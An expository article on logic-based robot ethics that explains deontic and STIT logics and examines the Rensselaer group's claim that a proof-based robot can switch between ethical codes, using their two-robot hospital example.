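# Can a Proof-Based Robot Run Under Any Ethical Code? Exchangeable Axioms in Logic-Based Robot Ethics

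## What does it mean to give a robot an ethical code in logic?

In logic-based robot ethics, a robot acts only after a computer program has proved, from rules that humans wrote in a formal language, that the action is permissible. Much of the work comes from the Rensselaer AI & Reasoning (RAIR) Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Two of its members, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, presented the idea at a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005. Other papers in the symposium volume (AAAI, 2005) started from one particular view of ethics, such as utilitarianism for the "Utilibot" or deontology in a paper on deontological machine ethics. Arkoudas and Bringsjord instead started from a logic for reasoning about what agents ought to do, and programmed it so that a machine could check the proofs.

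A year later, in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) asked how people can make sure that robots always behave correctly. Robots were about to work in hospitals and on battlefields, where a wrong act can kill. The researchers also asked how people can know beforehand, from reasons given in clear English, that a robot will behave correctly, and how they can know that it will keep to the particular code its human overseers chose. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in 2000 of a future of powerful and malicious machines, and the three researchers thought that engineers could prevent it by insisting on proofs. They did not think testing was enough, because a robot can pass every trial and still misbehave in the next case.

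Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, call a robot of this kind "logicist". In their account, the robot turns what it perceives into formulas and reasons over them automatically. The conclusion is another formula, which describes an action, and lower-level software translates that into movement.

### Formulas, axioms and proofs

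A formula is a statement in a language with an exact grammar. Bringsjord and colleagues give a small example with two formulas:

Loves(mary, tom)

∀x ∀y (Loves(x, y) → Loves(y, x))

The symbol ∀x means "for all x", and the arrow means "if … then". The formulas mean that Mary loves Tom and that whoever loves someone is loved in return. Both are axioms here, which means that the prover uses them without checking whether they are true.

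An inference rule lets a reasoner derive a new formula from formulas of a certain form. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which lets a reasoner infer q from p and p → q. In the example, the second axiom holds for everyone, so it holds for Mary and Tom, which gives Loves(mary, tom) → Loves(tom, mary). The first axiom supplies the "if" part, so modus ponens yields Loves(tom, mary) and completes the proof. A proof is a sequence of formulas in which each one is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones, and the last is the conclusion.

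Logicians write Φ ⊢ p when the conclusion p can be proved from the set of axioms Φ, and Φ ⊬ p when it cannot. Finding one proof is enough to establish Φ ⊢ p. Φ ⊬ p can be established with a countermodel, a situation in which every axiom is true and the conclusion is false. Sound inference rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so a countermodel rules out any proof. For example, without the second axiom above, Mary could love Tom without his loving her. The remaining axiom would then be true and the conclusion false, so the conclusion cannot be proved from that axiom alone. A long unsuccessful search would not establish this, because the program might have found a proof on its next attempt.

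The deletion left the prover and its rules unchanged, but an earlier conclusion no longer follows. The Rensselaer group relies on the same effect when it claims that one robot can run under many different codes.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, point out that even first-order logic, the logic used in the Mary and Tom example, is undecidable: no program can determine, for every set of axioms and every conclusion, whether a proof exists. A robot checking whether an action is permissible may therefore find a proof, find a countermodel, or get no answer. When the automated methods give no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues require the robot to suspend its behaviour and consult its overseers.

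The overseers must be able to read the reasoning. Many theorem provers use resolution, which suits machines but produces proofs that hardly anyone can follow. The 2006 paper recommends natural deduction, which roughly resembles the way mathematicians and philosophers reason, by making an assumption, seeing what follows, and then withdrawing the assumption.

### Obligatory, permissible, forbidden

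Nothing so far has to do with ethics. Deontic logic adds symbols for notions such as obligation and permission, and studies what these notions contribute to what follows from what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), most systems take "it is obligatory that" as basic and define the other notions from it, although a logician could equally begin with permission or prohibition. If O stands for obligatory, P for permissible, F for forbidden and ¬ for "not", the definitions look like this:

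| Basic notion | p is obligatory | p is permissible | p is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O p | ¬O ¬p | O ¬p |
| Permissible | ¬P ¬p | P p | ¬P p |
| Forbidden | F ¬p | ¬F p | F p |

Let p be "the patient receives her pain medication". In the top row, p is permissible if there is no obligation that she go without it, and forbidden if there is. Everything obligatory is also permissible in this scheme. In conversation, people often use "permissible" more narrowly, to mean that one may either do a thing or not do it. The encyclopedia calls this "optional".

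"Permissible" means the same as "not forbidden", but proving that an action is permissible takes much more than failing to prove that it is forbidden. Suppose a hospital's axioms contain nothing about playing music to patients. A prover will then be unable to prove either that playing music is forbidden or that it is permissible. A robot that needs a proof of permission will not play music, while a robot that may do anything not proved forbidden can. The 2006 method takes the cautious approach and requires a proof that every meaningful action is at least permissible.

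Bringsjord and colleagues use "deontic logic" more loosely than most logicians do, to mean any logic that formalizes an ethical code. It helps to keep the logic separate from the code. The logic determines what follows from an obligation, whatever the obligation is. Logic alone doesn't imply that patients ought to receive their pain medication, so somebody has to add that to the code as an axiom.

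### Standard deontic logic

The usual reference point is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It has a single deontic operator, O, which applies to a whole statement: O p means that it ought to be the case that p. Its three axiom schemas are patterns, and any formula can take the place of p and q:

- A1: every tautology, that is, every formula whose form alone makes it true, such as "p or not p"
- A2: O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
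- A3: O p → ¬O ¬p

The logic also has two rules of inference, modus ponens and a rule that allows the step from ⊢ p to ⊢ O p. Under the second rule, whatever is provable without further assumptions also ought to be the case.

Under A2, if a conditional ought to be true and its "if" part ought to be true, then its "then" part ought to be true. For example, if it ought to be that the ward records the allergies of any patient it admits, and it ought to be that the ward admits Mrs Jones, then it ought to be that the ward records her allergies. A3 excludes conflicts of duty, so it cannot be that something ought to be and its opposite ought to be too. The second rule makes every theorem of logic obligatory, which yields only empty obligations, such as that it ought to be that the patient is asleep or not asleep. It does not permit anyone to argue from "the patient is in pain" to "the patient ought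 to be in pain", because the patient's pain is a fact about the ward, not a theorem of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this rule as a technical convenience and notes that philosophers have disputed all of SDL's specifically deontic principles.

Logicians explain O using possible worlds. Relative to any given world, at least one world is acceptable. O p is true if p is true in all the acceptable worlds. A3 follows because if p is true in every acceptable world, and there is at least one, then "not p" cannot be true in all of them.

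The same picture shows that SDL does not prove O p → p. Let p mean that the patient receives the medication. Take a world in which a nurse withholds it, and let the only acceptable world be one in which the patient receives it. Then O p is true in the first world, but p is false. People violate obligations, so a logic that proved they were always fulfilled would be useless. But because O p does not guarantee p, a designer who gives a robot obligations still has to supply something that makes the robot fulfil them.

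For robots SDL has a more basic shortcoming, which is that no one in it does anything. "It ought to be that the patient receives her medication" leaves open whether the duty falls on the robot, the night nurse or the pharmacy. For their hospital example Bringsjord and colleagues therefore turned to a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in the axiomatized form that Yuko Murakami gave it (they call it MADL). It can express that a particular agent sees to it that p, and that a particular agent ought to see to it that p. They also sketch what Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, would need:

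∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙ₓ ¬p))

Here ∧ means "and", and ⊙ₓ ¬p means that x ought to see to it that p does not come about. Read literally, the formula means that every robot ought to prevent every injury to every human, even those far out of its reach. Writing the law in logic forces decisions that the English leaves open, such as how far this duty extends. A narrower duty would need a different formula.

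### Theories and codes

Philosophers disagree about what makes an act right, and their general answers are called ethical theories. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues sort these theories into families in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023), which includes a section by Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu. Four of these families matter most for what the Rensselaer group has built.

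In utilitarian theories, consequences determine what is right. Act utilitarianism, the simplest of them, holds that one should always perform the available action that produces the most happiness among everyone it can affect. Rule utilitarianism applies this test to general rules instead of single acts. Deontological theories rest on fixed principles, such as a prohibition on killing the innocent, that hold regardless of the consequences. In divine-command theories, an act is obligatory because God commands it and forbidden because God forbids it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu guess that these theories have the most adherents among the general public, and mention that Bringsjord prefers them too. In virtue ethics, the right act is the one that a person of good character, such as someone honest and brave, would perform.

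An ethical code is more modest and more specific than an ethical theory. Bringsjord and colleagues define it as a collection of ethical rules and principles, and their first example is Asimov's three laws. A code for a hospital robot would have to classify medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in given circumstances. A code for a military robot would have to forbid harming non-combatants, perhaps with a few exceptions. The 2006 paper does not strictly separate codes from theories, and lists utilitarianism and Kantianism among the things a code might include. By 2023 the group has the overseers pick a theory first, and then a code under that theory for the domain. Nallur and colleagues give the Nuremberg Code, on medical experiments with human subjects, and the US Laws of War as examples of codes.

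A prover needs different information depending on whether its axiom is an ethical theory or a specific rule. Suppose a robot could delay a patient's pain medication to save the hospital money. If its axiom is act utilitarianism, it can conclude nothing until other formulas describe what each available action would lead to and how good or bad that would be. If its axiom is a hospital rule that forbids delaying pain medication for reasons of cost, it only has to establish that the action is such a delay. A utilitarian and a deontologist might both accept that rule for different reasons, and the robot could apply it without information about which of them wrote it.

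### The deontic cognitive event calculus

The group's later work mostly uses a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). It builds on the event calculus, an older set of first-order axioms about which events happen when and which facts they start or end. DCEC adds operators for an agent's beliefs (B), knowledge (K), desires (D) and intentions (I). For example, B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes at time t that φ. DCEC also replaces the one-place obligation operator O, which applies to a single statement, with O(a, t, φ, χ), which means that agent a, at time t, ought to bring about χ if φ holds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that this form blocks the standard list of contradictions to which the one-place operator leads.

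One reason a robot needs formulas about minds is that some ethical principles judge an act partly by the intention behind it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a human or a dog. Both have the same options and value the outcomes alike, and both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. A principle that excuses harm only when the agent does not intend it would excuse only the other car, and a logic without an intention operator cannot express the difference. Timing also matters. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) observe in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the agent's beliefs and intentions at the moment of acting are what count.

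Ordinary first-order logic cannot treat these notions as further predicates like "Loves". Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that the killer is Moe. In fact, Moe owns the knife. First-order logic allows a name to be replaced with any other name for the same thing, so "the detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes "the detective knows that Moe is the killer". Three reasonable premises have then led to a contradiction. This would be dangerous in a robot, because in classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction, including the formula that the action under consideration is permissible. The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids the problem by temporarily replacing each formula about belief or knowledge with a single opaque symbol, so that the first-order part of the program cannot substitute names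 inside the formula.

DCEC also partly closes the gap that SDL leaves between having an obligation and acting on it. Under one of its rules, an agent intends χ if it believes φ, has an obligation to bring about χ when φ holds, and believes that it has this obligation. The rule describes an idealized agent that intends to fulfill every duty it recognizes, which few people would claim to do. This idealization is acceptable in a specification for a robot, provided that the robot's beliefs about its situation and its duties are right.

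Showing that something cannot be proved is harder in the richer logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use inference rules to define what DCEC's operators mean and reject the possible-worlds account, so the kind of countermodel that works for SDL is not available. In the algorithm that Govindarajulu and colleagues sketch for a fragment of DCEC, the prover alternates between first-order reasoning and the rules for belief and obligation, and reports failure once the rules add nothing new. Such a failure is guaranteed to mean that no proof exists only if the algorithm is complete, and in 2019 they still listed the completeness proof as future work.

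## What exactly is claimed about exchanging codes?

In the 2006 method, everything a robot reasons from belongs to one of three sets of formulas, all written in a single logic that Bringsjord and colleagues call L. The overseers start with an ethical code C, which philosophers would normally write in English, and the translation of C into L is the set Φ(C). A background ontology, Ω, contains general truths about time, actions, agents and objects, for example that if noon is later than ten and ten is later than eight, then noon is later than eight. It comes with a vocabulary for the robot's workplace, with symbols such as Patient, Medication and Surgical-Procedure, and the three researchers call it "ethics-free". The last set, Φ(D), describes the particular place where the robot works, such as the floor plan of its hospital. With ∪ for combining sets, the robot may perform an action a only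 if

Φ(C) ∪ Ω ∪ Φ(D) ⊢ Permissible(a)

To run the same robot under a different code C′, the overseers replace Φ(C) with Φ(C′) and keep the other two sets. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to enter Mrs Jones's room at two in the morning, and Φ(D) records that she has pressed her call button. If the code has an axiom that a robot may enter whenever the patient has called, the prover can derive permission. Now the overseers replace that axiom with one that lets a robot enter at night if a nurse has agreed. Φ(D) records no such agreement, so the prover can no longer derive permission and the robot stays outside, even though the floor plan, the time and the call are unchanged.

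Bringsjord and colleagues expected the three sets together to hold no more than about four million formulas, and no code to be particularly large. Exchanging codes would therefore change only a small part of the robot's knowledge. But they define the ontology as the non-ethical concepts that the code C presupposes, and a new code may presuppose new ones. The rule about the nurse needs a symbol for a nurse's agreement, and it is useless unless somebody records such agreements in Φ(D). Replacing Φ(C) alone is enough only if the existing vocabulary and facts cover the new code.

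### No preference among theories

Bringsjord and colleagues write that they "express no preferences over ethical theories," and they name utilitarianism, divine-command theory and Kantianism as possible contents of C. They know that ethicists and their own readers do have preferences, and they want to supply technology that supports those preferences, even for overseers who want to blend several theories.

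They do expect any code to contain the concepts of permission, obligation and prohibition, and to tend to treat harm to humans as unacceptable except in extreme cases. The method needs the three concepts because a prover cannot look for a proof that an action is permissible in a language that cannot express permissibility. But the method would work without the attitude to harm. The prover would derive permission to hurt someone from a cruel code just as readily, so only the people who choose the code can prevent that. In the group's own hospital example, one code obliges a robot to end a patient's life support.

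Whatever the code, Bringsjord and colleagues want proofs that the robots meet two conditions:

1. They take only permissible actions.
2. They perform all relevant obligatory actions, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

Neither condition specifies a particular duty, so both can stay in place when the code changes. That makes them more general than Asimov's laws, which are themselves a code. The proof test above ensures only the first condition. A robot that stands in the corridor all night does nothing impermissible, but it fails the patient whose medication is due. To meet the second condition, the robot must also look for its obligations and act on them. The three researchers admit that the conditions don't cover what to do once somebody has already failed in a duty, as the robot's human colleagues sometimes will.

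They also say that their approach cannot work for every robot in every environment. If humans cannot formulate an ethical code for a robot, the approach is "impotent". They strongly recommend that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations in which ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English. So the overseers can choose only among codes that somebody can state precisely, and there may be fewer of these than the list of famous theories suggests.

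### An older list of theories

James Gips had already covered this list fifteen years earlier in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991). Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, went through the main ethical theories one family at a time and asked whether a robot could run on them. He dismissed Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves". He wanted robots that behave more like ethical people, so he turned to the theories philosophers had worked out for people.

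For a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their results, Gips thought a robot would need four things: a way to describe the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to evaluate the predicted situation. He located the ethics in the evaluation, which usually has the form

Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ measures the happiness or well-being of person i, wᵢ is the weight given to that person, and Σ means the products are added up. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives itself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian weights all people equally. Someone who finds utilitarianism unjust could give more weight to those who are worse off. Each change of weights produces a different ethical theory, but the robot still describes, generates and predicts in the same way. Within this family of theories,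 Gips had therefore already separated an exchangeable ethical part from the part they all share. His main doubt was about measurement, because he did not see how anyone could predict different people's happiness in a form that could be added or even compared.

Deontological theories seemed more promising to Gips. He could imagine a program that used the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't kill" and "Keep your promise". But keeping a promise can cause somebody pain, which another rule forbids. Gert allows a violation when an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing everyone to commit it. Gips found this reasonable but hard to implement.

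In virtue ethics, Aristotle held that people become just or brave by practice. Gips thought this fit well with connectionist AI, which trains networks on examples, because both emphasize training over teaching abstract theory.

Gips left the choice of theory open and ended by asking which types could serve as the basis for an ethical robot. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a single method, formal proof, could work for all of them. Gips gives some reason to doubt this, since he found different obstacles for consequentialist and deontological theories and linked virtue ethics to a different kind of AI. He also complained that the systems in the ethics books often do not seem "nearly detailed enough" to program. If he was right, much of the work of exchanging one theory for another is making the new one precise.

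### The Four Steps

The group later turned the method into a procedure called the Four Steps. It first appeared in a chapter titled "Ethical Operating Systems", which the RAIR Lab dates to 2018 in its publication list. In the 2021 version by Bringsjord and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Select an ethical theory, or several.
2. Automate the search for proofs about which behaviour is ethical, using the theorem prover ShadowProver.
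3. Build this reasoning into the robot's operating system, where other software cannot get around it.
4. Install the result in a physical robot.

The theory comes in at the first step. The 2021 paper states that the framework can be applied to "any ethical theory, or collection or family thereof". In their part of the 2023 paper by Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write "any credible ethical theory or code". They add that a credible theory must be declarative, meaning that it consists of statements such as "It's impermissible to steal". They conclude that nobody can express an ethical theory in terms of modern machine learning.

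The word "credible" makes the claim safer but weaker. A logic can only take in statements, so if a theory must be expressible in statements to count as credible, the claim is partly true by definition. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply in effect that ethics is declarative content and has been for more than two thousand years. That seems right for the theories in textbooks, but it is less obvious for the moral training Aristotle described, where much of what a good person has learned may never take the form of a statement. Gips observed that people often turn virtue theories into rules for action, telling a person to act courageously instead of to be courageous. A logicist robot would need some translation of this kind.

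A theory must also determine how the deontic operators apply to actions, to states of affairs, or to both. These operators include obligatory, permissible, forbidden and supererogatory (good beyond what duty demands). In 2021 the group described the operators as common to all ethical theories, and in 2023 as common to all "genuine, robust" ones.

Gips's weighted sum shows what this requirement adds. The sum gives every action a score, but someone has to add a formula that determines which actions are obligatory or forbidden given their scores. Bringsjord and colleagues use one that is standard among formally minded ethicists: an action is obligatory for an agent at a given time if and only if, of all the options the agent then has, it maximizes happiness among all agents. People who prefer to speak of rights also need a connecting formula. In 2023, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu suggested that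 one agent has a right not to be harmed by another if and only if the other is obligated not to harm it.

The remaining requirement is that a cognitive calculus must be able to express the theory. A cognitive calculus consists of a formal language and a collection of inference rules. The language must contain operators for mental states and activities such as believing, knowing or intending. DCEC is one cognitive calculus, but there are infinitely many others, and the requirement leaves open which one to use. The 2021 paper uses two. Most of its example is in μC, a deliberately simple calculus whose only mental operators are for belief and common knowledge, but one clause of the ethical principle is in DCEC.

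The proof query also looks different from the one in 2006. Let Γ be the robot's background knowledge, Σ a description of the situation, and ρ an ethical principle. The prover then has to settle whether

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ ρ(a, α, t)

that is, whether it follows that action α, performed by agent a at time t, satisfies the principle. In 2006 the code was among the premises, to the left of the ⊢ sign. Here the principle is on the right, so exchanging it changes what the prover tries to prove. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the prover still needs to know what ρ amounts to. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that anyone can break a principle down into clauses that hold together exactly when the principle does, and those clauses have to come from somewhere.

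The 2021 example is weak evidence for exchange. It applies a single principle, the doctrine of double effect (which sets conditions for causing harm as a side effect), to a simulated military decision. The group says it had completed only the first of the Four Steps and partly done the other three. In 2023 Bringsjord and Govindarajulu point to a broader record. They say that they have, for the most part, worked at some point on each family of theories in their diagram, which also includes contract theories and egoism, and that they were then exploring Confucian ethics. This is good evidence that the group can formalize many kinds of theory, but weaker evidence that one robot can switch between them, because separate projects may use different logics and background knowledge. They were saving the complete account for two books that had not yet appeared.

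Their co-author Vivek Nallur has a different concern. More than one ethical principle may apply in real cases, so he thinks a procedure that begins by choosing a theory describes the problem incompletely. The codes could still be exchangeable if he is right, but exchanging them may not be enough.

### Three versions of the claim

Code-neutrality, the claim that the method works with any ethical code and prefers none, can mean at least three things, each of which would need different evidence.

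| Version | What the overseers change | What stays the same | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new logic for each code | The logic and the axioms | The general method and some of the software | Working logics for very different codes |
| New axioms in one logic | The axioms of the code | The logic, the prover, the ontology and the facts | One robot whose verdicts change when only its code changes |
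| One system for every credible theory | The theory chosen at the first step | The Four Steps and the requirements on theories | An argument that also covers theories nobody has encoded yet |

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues described exchanging codes sometimes as adopting a new logic and sometimes as adopting new axioms, without remarking on the shift. Their short answer to the problem of robot ethics is that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible "in a human-selected deontic logic". They call any logic that formalizes an ethical code a deontic logic, so selecting a code means selecting a logic. They kept this wording in the version that *IEEE Intelligent Systems* printed, so it is not a slip in a draft.

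Other remarks in the paper support this reading. According to the paper, Asimov's three laws require more expressive deontic logics than the ones it discusses. Its authors had already tried the method with an epistemic logic (a logic of knowledge), and they expected each further logic to be easier to implement because similar logics can share much of their program code. Other researchers still build logics for single theories. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a "Formula of the Universal Law Logic", named after the version of Kant's categorical imperative that Gips had thought might be tough to implement.

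But Bringsjord and colleagues treat the logic as given when they describe the three sets of formulas. Φ(C) is the formalization of C "in some computational logic L" whose grammar and rules of proof somebody has already specified, and the ontology and the facts are also in L. In the hospital example, too, all four codes are in one logic.

A hospital could reasonably treat new axioms in the same logic as a change of settings, but a new logic as a new robot. If only the axioms change, the prover and the other two sets can stay as they are. If the logic changes, somebody has to rewrite the ontology and the floor plan in the new language, or show that the old formulas still mean the same there. They also have to check the new rules of inference and the prover that applies them.

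The Four Steps do not settle whether exchanging codes means exchanging only axioms, because an engineer could follow them with one calculus for all theories or with a different calculus for each. Bringsjord and colleagues mention a variant of the utilitarian formula on which an action is obligatory if and only if the agent believes that it maximizes happiness. In μC this takes only a new axiom, since the language already has a belief operator. Ordinary first-order logic has no such operator, so someone working in it would first need a richer logic. The more a logic can express, the more often a change of code is only a change of axioms, which is a good reason to start with a very expressive one. However, every operator brings its own rules of inference, and these apply to every code installed in that logic.

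## How does a change of axioms change what two hospital robots do?

Bringsjord and colleagues' 2006 paper works through an example in which the logic stays the same and only the axioms change. The example is set in 2020, in a hospital where robots staff the intensive-care unit overnight. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but has extreme pain and needs a very costly medication to control it.

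Each robot can take one harmful action. R1 can end H1's life support without human authorization, so that her organs go to five people on waiting lists who will soon die without them. R2 can delay H2's medication to save money for a hospital that has little. In the formulas, *term* and *delay* stand for these actions. The researchers chose harmful actions to show how proofs could protect people from dangerous robots.

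### Choices and duties

The codes are written in MADL, with two operators for each robot. Δ₁p means that R1 sees to it that p, and ⊙₁p means that R1 ought to see to it that p. Δ₂ and ⊙₂ have the same meanings for R2.

MADL belongs to the family of STIT logics, named after "see to it that". *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) explains STIT operators in terms of choices. At any moment several things could happen, and each choice an agent makes rules some of them out. An agent sees to it that p if p holds in every possibility that its choice leaves open.

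The hospital case has four possibilities, since each robot may either do its harmful action or refrain. If R1 ends the life support, two remain, one in which H2 gets her medication on time and one in which she doesn't. R1 has then seen to it that the life support ends, but it has not determined whether H2 gets her medication on time. Neither robot can by itself guarantee an outcome that depends on both.

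An agent's obligations depend on which of its choices count as ideal. The agent ought to see to it that p if p holds in every possibility that an ideal choice leaves open. In Horty's original utilitarian version, values attached to the possibilities determine which choices are ideal. Lyon and van Berkel leave out the values and require only that every agent always has at least one ideal choice, so no agent has a duty it cannot fulfil.

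Bringsjord and colleagues stress that ⊙₁p does not mean "it ought to be the case that R1 sees to it that p", which would reintroduce SDL's agentless operator.

### The codes and the outcomes

The four codes are named J, J\*, O and O\*. (The code O is unrelated to SDL's obligation operator.) Each name is also a formula that is true when that code is in force.

| Code | Formula | What it requires |
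|---|---|---|
| J | J → ⊙₁ term | R1 ought to end H1's life support |
| J\* | (J\* → J) ∧ (J\* → ⊙₂ delay) | The same, and R2 ought to delay H2's medication |
| O | O → ⊙₂ ¬delay | R2 ought not to delay H2's medication |
| O\* | (O\* → O) ∧ (O\* → ⊙₁ ¬term) | The same, and R1 ought not to end H1's life support |

All these formulas stay in the robots' knowledge permanently. The overseers put a code in force by adding its name as an axiom, and they switch codes by replacing that one symbol with another.

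The paper's English version of J\* mistakenly gives R1 the duty to delay H2's medication. H2 is R2's patient, and the formula gives the duty to R2. If somebody wrote the axiom from the English, the prover could no longer show that R2 delays the medication, and J\* would lose the consequence that makes it the worst of the four codes.

Bringsjord and colleagues describe J as a very harsh utilitarian code and O as closer to common sense. But J's formula includes nothing about happiness or the five people who need organs. A utilitarian might arrive at J by comparing five deaths with one, but that reasoning takes place outside the logic, and the robot receives only the result. The example therefore tests whether specific duties can be exchanged, which is easier than exchanging the theories behind them.

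The prover also receives four formulas that label what the robots bring about together. The one for the best outcome is

(Δ₁ ¬term ∧ Δ₂ ¬delay) → (+!!)

and the other three have the same form.

| R1 | R2 | Label | The researchers' comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Delivers medication | (+!!) | What everyone wants |
| Keeps life support on | Delays medication | (−) | Bad, but relatively mild |
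| Ends life support | Delivers medication | (−!) | Quite bad |
| Ends life support | Delays medication | (−!!) | The worst |

The researchers used these marks instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that they were evaluating outcomes in a utilitarian way. The prover treats (+!!) as a symbol with no internal structure, so it could just as well be called q.

### From duty to action

So far the formulas do not determine what either robot does. Under O\*, R1 ought not to end the life support, but the label (+!!) requires that it actually refrains, and agents can violate their obligations in MADL just as they can in SDL. Bringsjord and colleagues connect the two with an extra premise:

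⊙₁(⊙₁ p) → Δ₁ p

The matching premise for R2 is that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. The researchers call these doubled obligations "stringent". They explain that you may simply be obligated to arrive at a meeting on time, but your obligation is more demanding if you are obligated to see to it that you are obligated. They call the premise a "natural and key assumption".

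The codes contain only single obligations, however, and the premise applies only to doubled ones. The paper does not spell out the missing step. It can be derived from the axioms that van Berkel and Lyon, in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, built on the earlier utilitarian STIT logic. Let ◇p mean that p is possible at the present moment, and □p that p is settled, which means that it holds whatever anyone now chooses. Then:

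1. ⊙₁p → ◇⊙₁p, because whatever is the case is possible.
2. ◇⊙₁p → □⊙₁p, because an agent's duties at a moment do not depend on what anyone chooses at that moment.
3. □⊙₁p → ⊙₁⊙₁p, because something settled holds in every possibility, including all the ideal ones.

Together these give ⊙₁p → ⊙₁⊙₁p, so every obligation is already stringent, including the one to arrive at the meeting on time. This supplies the missing step but removes the distinction the researchers wanted to draw. Their premise amounts to assuming that R1 and R2 do everything they ought to do.

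Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that the premise might be provable, since they see it as a counterpart of a well-known theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the theorem is only about what is necessary, and the premise is about what an agent does. An example from Lyon and van Berkel shows that the premise is not a theorem of their version of the logic. Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other on a British road, where the law obliges both to keep left. Jade can still keep right, and if she does, she violates her duty to keep left, which is stringent by the three steps above. Every axiom of the logic is true in this situation and the premise is false, so the premise does not follow from the axioms.

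Adding the premise to the logic as a law that holds in every possibility would not help either. Agents would then have no choices that violate a duty, and R1 under O\* could no longer end the life support. The premise makes better sense as a description of how engineers have built these two robots. Whether it is true depends on the software that turns conclusions into movement, and somebody has to check that software separately.

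### The four answers

The query for every code is whether (+!!) can be proved from the formulas when that code is in force. Bringsjord and colleagues report a proof for only one code, O\*. The proof goes as follows.

1. O\* is in force.
2. O is in force, by O\* → O.
3. ⊙₂ ¬delay, by O → ⊙₂ ¬delay.
4. ⊙₁ ¬term, by O\* → ⊙₁ ¬term.
5. ⊙₂⊙₂ ¬delay and ⊙₁⊙₁ ¬term, since every obligation is stringent.
6. Δ₂ ¬delay and Δ₁ ¬term, by the premise that robots fulfil stringent obligations.
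7. (+!!), by the label formula for the best outcome.

Without the premise used at line 6, the proof establishes two duties but not that the robots fulfill them. Both robots could misbehave even if every remaining formula were true, so the answer for O\* would be no, as it is for the other three codes.

Under O alone, R2 delivers the medication, but no axiom covers R1. If R1 ends the life support, O and the other formulas can all be true while (+!!) is false. This countermodel shows that (+!!) does not follow from them, so the answer is no. The researchers conclude that the best outcome "can be obtained only if" O\* is in force. That is too strong, because R1 may happen to leave the life support on under O, although O does not guarantee it.

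The general method would constrain R1, because it requires a proof of permission for every meaningful action. O does not prove that R1 may end the life support, since O is also true under O\*, where R1 may not. A robot that acts only with such a proof would therefore leave H1 connected, and the best outcome would follow. The example's formulas include the premise that robots fulfil their duties, but R1 is unconstrained under O only because they omit the rule that robots refrain from whatever they cannot prove permissible.

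Under J, the prover can show that R1 ends H1's life support, but not what R2 does. If R2 delivers the medication, the label is (−!), and if R2 delays it, the label is (−!!). (+!!) does not follow in either case.

The proof for J\* follows the same steps as the proof for O\*. J\* gives J, J gives ⊙₁ term, and J\* also gives ⊙₂ delay. R1 therefore ends the life support and R2 delays the medication, which yields (−!!), the worst outcome. The prover can guarantee this outcome under J\* just as it can guarantee the best outcome under O\*.

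| Code in force | R1 | R2 | Outcome proved | (+!!)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Ends life support | Not determined | No single one | No |
| J\* | Ends life support | Delays medication | (−!!) | No |
| O | Not determined | Delivers medication | No single one | No |
| O\* | Keeps life support on | Delivers medication | (+!!) | Yes |

Other axioms produce the two remaining outcomes. J and O concern different robots, so both can be in force at once, and together they prove (−!). Getting (−) would require a fifth code under which R1 ought to keep the life support on and R2 ought to delay the medication. The patients, the robots and the logic stay the same in every case, so in this small example the change in conduct comes from the axioms alone.

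The group carried out the example in Athena, Arkoudas's system for building and checking proofs. Bringsjord and colleagues also invite readers to repeat the reasoning with any standard first-order prover. The deontic operators become functions, and a predicate T marks what is a theorem, so that the duty O\* gives R1 becomes

O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term)))

According to Lyon and van Berkel, the group's Athena encoding could verify proofs, but it had no search procedure guaranteed to stop and no way to explain a failed search. This matters for the three negative answers, which need countermodels. With two robots and two actions, countermodels like the one for O are easy to construct by hand. For larger codes, Lyon and van Berkel provide a procedure that always ends with a proof or a countermodel.

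### Who decides which outcome is best?

Bringsjord and colleagues then use the four answers to choose a code. The system assumes each code in turn, searches for a proof of (+!!), and chooses O\* because only O\* yields one. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, also presents the example as a system that picks the code with a desirable outcome, and Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, write that Athena queries the candidates "in order to decide which amongst them should be operative."

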